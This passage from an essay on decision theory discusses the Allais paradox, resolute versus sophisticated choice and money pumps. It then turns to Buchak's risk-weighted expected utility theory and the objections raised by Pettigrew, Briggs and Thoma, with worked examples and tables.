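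This objection came up when Ihor defended McClennen's position in *On The Independence Axiom*, a recent essay on the forum LessWrong. Ihor keeps dynamic consistency and drops separability. The essay mainly argues that Hammond's theorem makes independence sufficient for avoiding money pumps, but not necessary. A money pump is a sequence of choices in which an agent pays for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory. Ihor replies that an agent who always carries out her plan can't be exploited by someone who relies on her changing her mind halfway.

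In the comments, Elliott Thornley corrected a claim that sophisticated choosers are safe too, since they can pay for what they could have had for free, as the $1,000 example shows. Ihor added a note conceding this. Thornley also raised a dilemma for the resolute chooser, which he credited to Gustafsson. If she still prefers B at 9:05, taking A means acting against her preference, which looks irrational. If she has come to prefer A, she no longer has the preferences she was supposed to be defending.

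Ihor answered that the agent's preferences are always about the whole course of events and never change. In the urn case, she prefers Option 1 to Option 2 at 8:55 and still does at 9:05, so she neither acts against her preferences nor revises them. This is a good answer for Machina's agent, but it is less clearly available to McClennen's, who in Lotito's account deliberately makes a choice that she would then prefer not to make. Lotito treats the two theories as substantially equivalent because the agents behave alike, but Thornley's dilemma affects them differently.

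Another commenter objected that dropping separability means passing up available money, which is what makes money pumps bad. Machina's agent would say that, given what an orange ball would have paid, A satisfies her preferences better than B does. The disagreement is then about whether a preference that depends on what can no longer happen deserves the same weight as one about what still can. The $1,000 example shows only that an agent who has such preferences does better if she acts on them, which doesn't settle how much weight they deserve.

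The essay's positive case for the Allais choices is weaker. Ihor suggests that a large safety net makes it reasonable to take more risk elsewhere. As one commenter pointed out, the Allais chooser does the reverse. She plays safe when the 89% prize is $1 million and gambles when it is nothing. Ihor also argues that investors who maximise their long-run growth rate are resolute, because they evaluate a whole sequence of bets and stick to their strategy. But any dynamically consistent agent sticks to her strategy, including an expected utility maximiser. To show that these investors violate separability, Ihor would need a case where they refuse a bet they would choose if they were deciding afresh.

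### Can people do it?

Even if being resolute would be better, it may not be possible. Hammond's potential addict would like to try the drug and then stop, but Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, doubts that the addict will have the willpower. He should be sophisticated and leave the drug alone. The same advice applies at the urn to anyone who knows she would give in and take B, and for her the $1,000 may be worth paying.

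Sticking to a plan after drawing a white ball is easier than resisting an addiction, though, because the ball doesn't give the agent a craving, and people often keep commitments that have become inconvenient. According to Verbeek, McClennen claimed that resolute choice is superior only when the agent's earlier and later selves can agree on what is best. With the $1,000 offer, they can at least agree that being resolute is better than being sophisticated. After a white ball, the resolute chooser has $1 million and the sophisticated chooser has $999,000, and even someone who would rather have B prefers the larger sum. Without the offer, the sophisticated chooser gets B after a white ball, which the later self prefers to A. So McClennen's argument is stronger in the tree with the offer than in the plain Allais tree.

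The agent is still tempted after the offer, because by 9:05 she has already saved the $1,000 and won't lose it by taking B.

### Does doing better show that a method is rational?

McClennen judges ways of choosing by their results. Verbeek argues that good results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a way of choosing to be rational. He discusses choice over time and sets independence aside, but his argument bears on McClennen's method.

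Verbeek starts from a point made by the philosopher David Velleman. If we pick a method of choice because it brings better results, we are already using a standard of rational choice to decide what the standard should be. Verbeek compares action with belief. The truth of a belief doesn't show that the person was rational to hold it, since a careful inquirer can reach a false conclusion and a careless one can reach a true one by luck. He also discusses the toxin puzzle, in which a millionaire will give you a million dollars if you can form the intention now to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make you sick for a day or two. You needn't drink it to keep the money. A resolute person can form the intention and collect the money, but that may show only that it is beneficial to be the kind of person who would drink the toxin, not that drinking it is rational.

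Verbeek thinks different situations call for different methods. The potential addict should be sophisticated. A boy who finds girls repulsive, and expects to change his mind, should be myopic and let it happen rather than enrol in an all-male boarding school. Someone who wants to minimise her greatest possible regret should be resolute. Suppose she can choose among three gambles whose payoffs depend on which of three events occurs:

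| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $5 | $2 | $10 |
| Y | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| Z | $0 | $10 | $4 |

Her regret is the gap between what she gets and the most she could have got in the same event. With all three gambles available, the greatest possible regret is $8 for X, $9 for Y and $10 for Z, so she plans to take X. If she has to give up Y first and then compares only X and Z, the figures become $8 for X and $6 for Z, so she would choose Z. Verbeek says she should still take X because she may regret having passed up Y, which by her own standard is a reason to take account of the gamble she gave up.

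An Allais chooser could say the same if she cares about the overall pattern of risk and not just how much money she ends up with. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if an agent values a risky prospect in its own right, and not merely for the outcomes it may lead to, we can't use her behaviour in sequential choices to show that she is irrational.

Verbeek's objection also applies to McClennen's opponents who use money-pump arguments. They call certain preferences irrational because those preferences lead to losses, so they too treat success as a test of rationality. If losing $1,000 doesn't show that the sophisticated chooser is irrational, it can't show that her preferences are irrational either. Verbeek does give success a smaller role, requiring that we have good reason to believe our method won't fail in the circumstances we face. By that standard, the dominated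 plan counts seriously against sophisticated choice, but it doesn't prove that resolute choice is rational.

### How much of the past?

If past risks count, it is hard to say how far back to count them. Suppose the agent reached the urn only by winning a lottery that gave her a 10% chance of admission and otherwise nothing. If we count from the lottery, "A if white" gives her a 10% chance of $1 million, while "B if white" gives her a 1% chance of $5 million and an 8.9% chance of $1 million. She will probably get nothing under either plan, as with Options 3 and 4, and she may well prefer B. So her choice at 9:05 can depend on whether she counts the lottery, and perhaps on gambles she took years ago.

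McClennen can say that the relevant past begins when the agent adopted her plan. This tells her how far back to look, but two people with the same history and the same tastes may then choose differently because one of them planned earlier. Machina's method sets no such starting point, so the agent must either treat her whole life as one tree or decide which part of it to count. Separability avoids this problem because it requires her to ignore the past when she chooses.

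Gul and Lantto look for a middle position. One reason the past might matter is that the agent is disappointed or elated by how chance has turned out. But sometimes chance leaves her opportunities as they were, so Gul and Lantto weaken separability to apply only in such cases. Under their condition, if a lottery was among the best available at the start, and she later faces a choice that includes it and offers nothing new, taking it must still be acceptable.

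They prove that, for an agent who ranks lotteries continuously and prefers better chances of better prizes, this weaker condition is equivalent to betweenness, which means that if she is indifferent between two lotteries, she is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. The condition is also equivalent to being able to combine best plans branch by branch. If "drive in rain, cycle in sunshine" and "take the bus in rain, walk in sunshine" are both best, then "drive in rain, walk in sunshine" must be best too.

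Betweenness is weaker than independence, and some agents with the Allais preferences satisfy it, but the agent in the $1,000 example does not. If we lower B's chance of $5 million until she is indifferent between B and A, we get a new gamble, B*. Replacing B with B* makes Option 2 worse, so she still prefers Option 1. Option 1 is A, and the new Option 2 is an 11% chance of B* and an 89% chance of A. So she is indifferent between A and B* but prefers either one to this mixture of them.

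Now suppose she can either take B* at once or enter the first tree with B* in place of B. After a white ball she can have either B* or $1 million, the same two prospects she could have secured at the start. She must still refuse B* to avoid a plan she ranks lower, and disappointment can't explain this refusal because she has neither lost nor gained anything.

An agent who prefers A to B can satisfy betweenness. She has trouble only in the second tree, where she plans on B but, after a white ball is drawn, can take a sure million that she couldn't have taken before. Gul and Lantto conclude that a reasonable theory of sequential choice should allow only preferences that satisfy betweenness. Machina could reject even their weakened condition, but he would then have to explain why a past risk should still matter when it hasn't changed what the agent can get.

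## Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility and the problem of later choices

Gul and Lantto's test rules out the agent in the $1,000 example, who prefers B to A but takes Option 1 over Option 2. Lara Buchak thinks this agent may be perfectly rational. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that an agent's beliefs and desires don't settle what the agent should do under risk. The agent must also decide how much a risk of something worse should count against a chance of something better, and reasonable people can differ about this.

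Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* compares two people who both prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences in the same way, with a utility function that flattens out as the sums get larger. This fits Alice but seems to misdescribe Bob.

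Many theorists would answer that utility is just whatever number represents a person's preferences, so it can't misdescribe Bob. Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin against them. It concerns an expected utility maximiser who, however rich she is, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If her utility function never gets steeper as her wealth grows, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all, and hardly anyone is that cautious.

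### The formula

List a lottery's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome. She then adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is her probability of getting at least that better outcome. The risk function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1.

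If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility, because each u(xᵢ) is added with weight pᵢ + … + pₙ and subtracted with weight pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ, which leaves pᵢu(xᵢ).

Suppose instead that Bob values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². The coin toss for $100 is worth only 0.5² × $100 = $25 to him, so he takes the $50. He also refuses to risk $100 on a coin toss to win $110. He is cautious about larger bets too, but he avoids Rabin's absurd result because he will risk $1,000 on a coin toss if he stands to win more than $3,000.

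A convex r, such as p², gets steeper as p approaches 1 and makes the agent risk-averse. *Buchak on risk and rationality*, a post on the blog M-Phi, gives √p as an example of a function that makes the agent risk-seeking. At one extreme, r(p) is zero for every p below 1, and the agent considers only the worst outcome.

Economists developed such formulas in the 1980s and called them "rank-dependent", because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the others. John Quiggin's version takes the probabilities as given, while David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa's weights events directly, without a separate measure of belief. Buchak separates belief from attitude to risk. Preferences that satisfy her axioms determine one probability function, one risk function, and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

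### The Allais choices again

Give nothing a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and let r(p) = p².

| | Calculation | REU | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| Option 3 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Option 4 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (10/11)² × 2 | 1.65 | 1.82 |

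This agent takes Options 1 and 3. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take Options 2 and 3, so the preference for Option 1 comes entirely from the risk function. Raising the chance of at least $1 million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the score, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. Whatever the utilities, an REU maximiser can have the Allais preferences only if 1 − r(0.99) is greater than r(0.11) − r(0.10). Any strictly convex r meets this condition.

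She also prefers B to A by a wide margin, so she will want B after a white ball in the first tree. She violates betweenness too. B*, the weaker version of B that she likes exactly as much as A, has about a 71% chance of $5 million. Under betweenness, an 11% chance of B* and an 89% chance of $1 million should score the same as B*, but it scores only 0.943.

### What is left of the sure-thing principle

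Buchak's axioms keep the sure-thing principle only for "comonotonic" options, meaning options whose outcomes put the states in the same order from worst to best. The Allais options aren't all comonotonic, because the 1% state is worse than the 89% state in Option 2 but better in Option 4, so the restricted principle doesn't apply.

Buchak puts the axiom in terms of trades between states. Suppose a coin toss pays nothing on heads and $170 on tails, and the agent is just willing to give up $20 on tails to get $10 more on heads. If the toss pays $100 on heads and $70 on tails, she may refuse the same trade, because it now takes money from the worse outcome. An expected utility maximiser who values every dollar equally must treat the two trades alike. Buchak compares the agent to someone who would take $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not the reverse.

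Another of Buchak's axioms rules out the possibility that such an agent is just a pessimist, who thinks heads more likely when heads is bad for her. If she would rather have the better of two prizes on one event than on another, she must prefer the same event for the better prize in any other pair, so her view of which event is more likely can't depend on the prizes. The axioms also require her to prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better.

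### Can expected utility theory absorb the cases?

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can, provided we redescribe the outcomes. He includes in each outcome the option it came from, so "$5 million from Option 2" is a different outcome from "$5 million from Option 3". The utility of each redescribed outcome is its contribution to the option's REU, divided by its probability. Hammond similarly counted resolutions among the consequences.

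In Option 2, the $1 million contributes (0.99² − 0.10²) × 1 = 0.9701 to the REU, and dividing by its probability of 0.89 gives a new utility of 1.09. The $5 million contributes 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, and dividing by its probability of 0.10 gives a new utility of 0.2. The utility of winning nothing stays at 0. The expected value of these new utilities is 0.9901, the same as the old REU.

Buchak had objected in her book that such schemes give inconsistent answers when two states yield equally good outcomes. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, her reply to Pettigrew and Briggs, she accepts that Pettigrew solves this by grouping those outcomes together. But the new utilities strangely rank $5 million below $1 million in Option 2. Worse, the ranking depends on where we put the zero. Utilities of −2, −1 and 0 represent the same preferences as 0, 1 and 2, but from them Pettigrew's method produces −3.98,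 −1.09 and 0, which ranks $5 million highest again. If there is a fact about how the agent ranks the redescribed outcomes, these numbers don't represent it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends redescription in general. On his view, utility covers everything the agent ultimately cares about, and expected utility theory can and should fit any behaviour. The position is coherent, but someone who holds it can't use the theory to show that the Allais chooser is irrational. Neither can someone who accepts Pettigrew's defence, since it also counts her preferences over money as rational.

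Pettigrew's second argument treats the value an agent gives an option as an estimate of the utility it will yield. If one bet pays 100 units of utility when a fair coin lands heads and another pays 100 when it lands tails, an expected utility maximiser values each at 50, while an agent with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet yields 100 and the other nothing. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second, so the second agent's estimates are further from the truth either way.

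Buchak answers that an option's REU ranks it as a means to the agent's ends and isn't a forecast. She adds that an agent who cares more about bad results will also care more about errors in estimating them. But she concedes that her theory can't portray an agent as simply trying to estimate values accurately.

### Turning down free information

Suppose the agent is about to choose between Options 1 and 2 when someone offers to tell her the colour of the ball first, for free. If she chooses now, she takes Option 1, which scores 1. If she accepts the offer, she faces the first tree, where she will take B after a white ball and so end up with Option 2, which scores 0.9901.

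So a sophisticated chooser asks not to be told the colour. She does this to prevent a later change in her preferences from overriding her present choice, not because she fears bad news. An expected utility maximiser never has this reason to refuse, because what she would choose after hearing the colour always agrees with her best plan beforehand.

If the agent's utility is linear in money up to $1 million, she will pay as much as $9,900 to avoid hearing the colour or to fix A in advance, so she would pay the $1,000 charge in McClennen's example. A resolute chooser can hear the colour and still take A.

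### Does the theory permit dominated plans?

The philosopher Rachael Briggs makes the refusal look worse by adding a bonus. Suppose the agent gets $1,000 for listening. She still refuses, since the bonus is too small to make Option 2 better than Option 1, and ends up with $1 million. But if she had listened and then taken A, she would have had $1,001,000 whatever the colour of the ball. Briggs's argument, as Buchak restates it, has two premises:

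1. REU theory sometimes permits an agent to choose a plan that is dominated by another plan available to her.
2. Choosing such a plan is irrational.

Buchak rejects the first premise. Myopic choosers do pick dominated plans, but she thinks their way of choosing is a mistake. Resolute choosers don't pick them. Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, reports that Buchak answers the case of sophisticated choosers by saying the better plan isn't really available to them. The agent can decide now whether to listen, and later whether to take A, but she can't choose the whole sequence at any one time. Buchak compares her to someone who pays full price for a baseball ticket because she has no coupon.

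Briggs replies in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015) that a plan can be available even if it is not available at any single moment. The agent only has to listen and then choose A, and she can do both.

Buchak replies that this depends on what an agent is. On one view, an agent is a series of momentary selves, each of which makes its own decisions. The self at 8:55 can bribe or restrain the self at 9:05, but can't choose for her, just as she can't choose for another person. Sophisticated choice makes sense on this view, and the better plan is unavailable. On the other view, a single agent lasts through time and controls whole plans. Then the better plan is available, but she should be resolute and carry it out. Briggs's argument requires combining sophisticated choice with the wider notion of availability, and Buchak sees no reason to do so.

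Briggs takes Buchak to reject the second premise as well, on the ground that we can explain and vindicate the agent's choices. Briggs objects that a dominated plan is worse by the agent's own standards and frustrates her aim of getting the best consequences. Buchak says she agrees, but she denies that it is irrational to have preferences that call for sophisticated or resolute choice. An agent with such preferences would choose a dominated plan if she were myopic, but she does not have to be myopic.

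Buchak further defends the sophisticated chooser by treating her two selves as players in a game. The first decides whether to listen, and the second, who knows the colour, chooses between A and B. Both would prefer $1,001,000 to the $1 million they end up with. This result is unfortunate, but neither player is irrational on the standard view of such games, because each does the best she can given what the other will do.

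This is easier to accept for two strangers than for one woman whose tastes don't change between 8:55 and 9:05. Buchak seems to share this concern, since she allows that resolute choice may be best if one person's selves have a unity that separate people lack. An expected utility maximiser can accept both sophisticated choice and the idea that standards of rationality apply to an agent over time, but Buchak concedes that her own theory is incompatible with accepting both.

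### Breaking a large problem into parts

Briggs also points out that the sure-thing principle makes decisions easier. Someone who accepts it can reduce one branch of a problem to a single number and ignore the details. An REU maximiser often can't, because the value of the branch depends on the rest of the problem.

B, for example, is as good as a sure prize with a utility of 1.65 when taken alone. It has the same value in the second tree, where an orange ball pays nothing. In the first tree, where an orange ball pays $1 million, getting B after a white ball is only as good as getting a sure prize with a utility of 0.95, which is slightly worse than $1 million.

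Buchak uses the same dependence to answer another objection, that a risk-seeking agent will take a bet on an event and a bet against it, both at worse than even odds, though together they guarantee a loss. Buchak replies that the agent would take either bet alone but not both, because holding the first changes the value of the second.

Buchak shows that her theory only partly loses the ability to simplify decisions. In Briggs's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so she can assess the two groups separately as long as the chance of a curse stays fixed. She can't do the same with "topping" and "no topping", because each contains both good and bad outcomes. Buchak suggests that this matches our sense of which divisions are useful, since the curse is what matters. But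 dividing the first Allais tree by the colour of the ball is just as natural, and the method fails there because the $1 million on orange lies between B's two prizes.

### One bet or a lifetime of bets

If an REU maximiser can't judge one branch without looking at the others, it is unclear whether she can judge today's choice without looking at tomorrow's. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, turns this into a dilemma, starting from a bet that Paul Samuelson reported offering a colleague. The bet gave an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused it but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser can't have both preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach over the hundred bets.

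REU theory seems to justify the colleague's choices. If he values every dollar equally and r(p) = p², one bet scores −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25. With three bets, he can lose $300, break even, win $300 or win $600, and the series scores −300 + 300 × [(7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)²] = 9.375.

| Number of bets | REU of the series | REU per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25.00 | −$25.00 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
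| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 100 | $4,004.56 | $40.05 |

As the series gets longer, the score per bet approaches $50, the bet's average payoff.

But people rarely face a risk only once. Thoma's examples include taking an unreliable train to work and eating at a restaurant where the food is sometimes awful. If a resolute chooser should take into account everything that could change her decision, her plan must also cover the risks she will face later. She will then accept the $200 bet every time, much as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would. The mathematical result concerns repetitions of one gamble. Thoma extends it by treating a typical day's or month's choices as a single gamble that repeats, and offers the more general claim about mixed small gambles as speculation.

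Buchak could instead let the agent judge each choice by itself, or not require her to be resolute. Then the same risk function r is compatible with accepting every bet, refusing every bet, or accepting only some. Buchak wants r to describe a stable trait, namely how prudent or venturesome the agent is. But a very cautious agent who thinks about her whole life may take bets that a bolder one, who considers them one at a time, turns down. The theory would also give an agent little guidance about what to do.

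Sophisticated choice does not fully solve the problem either. Facing exactly a hundred bets, the sophisticated colleague knows he would refuse the last one, so he refuses the one before it, and so on back to the first. He would pay up to $4,004.56 to bind himself to take them all. If he never knows which bet will be the last, he can't start this backward reasoning, and Thoma argues that he too may accept the bets.

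The Allais preferences can disappear in the same way. Suppose the agent will face the choice between Options 1 and 2 several times, and her utilities add up. Over two rounds, always taking Option 2 scores 1.9998, slightly less than the 2 from always taking Option 1. Over three rounds, Option 2 scores 3.02, more than Option 1's 3, so she chooses as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would. But few people will be offered a million dollars even once, and a lifetime of small bets would do little to even out a risk that size. Buchak can therefore still defend the Allais chooser, but it is harder for her to defend Samuelson's colleague, who will face $100 risks for the rest of his life.
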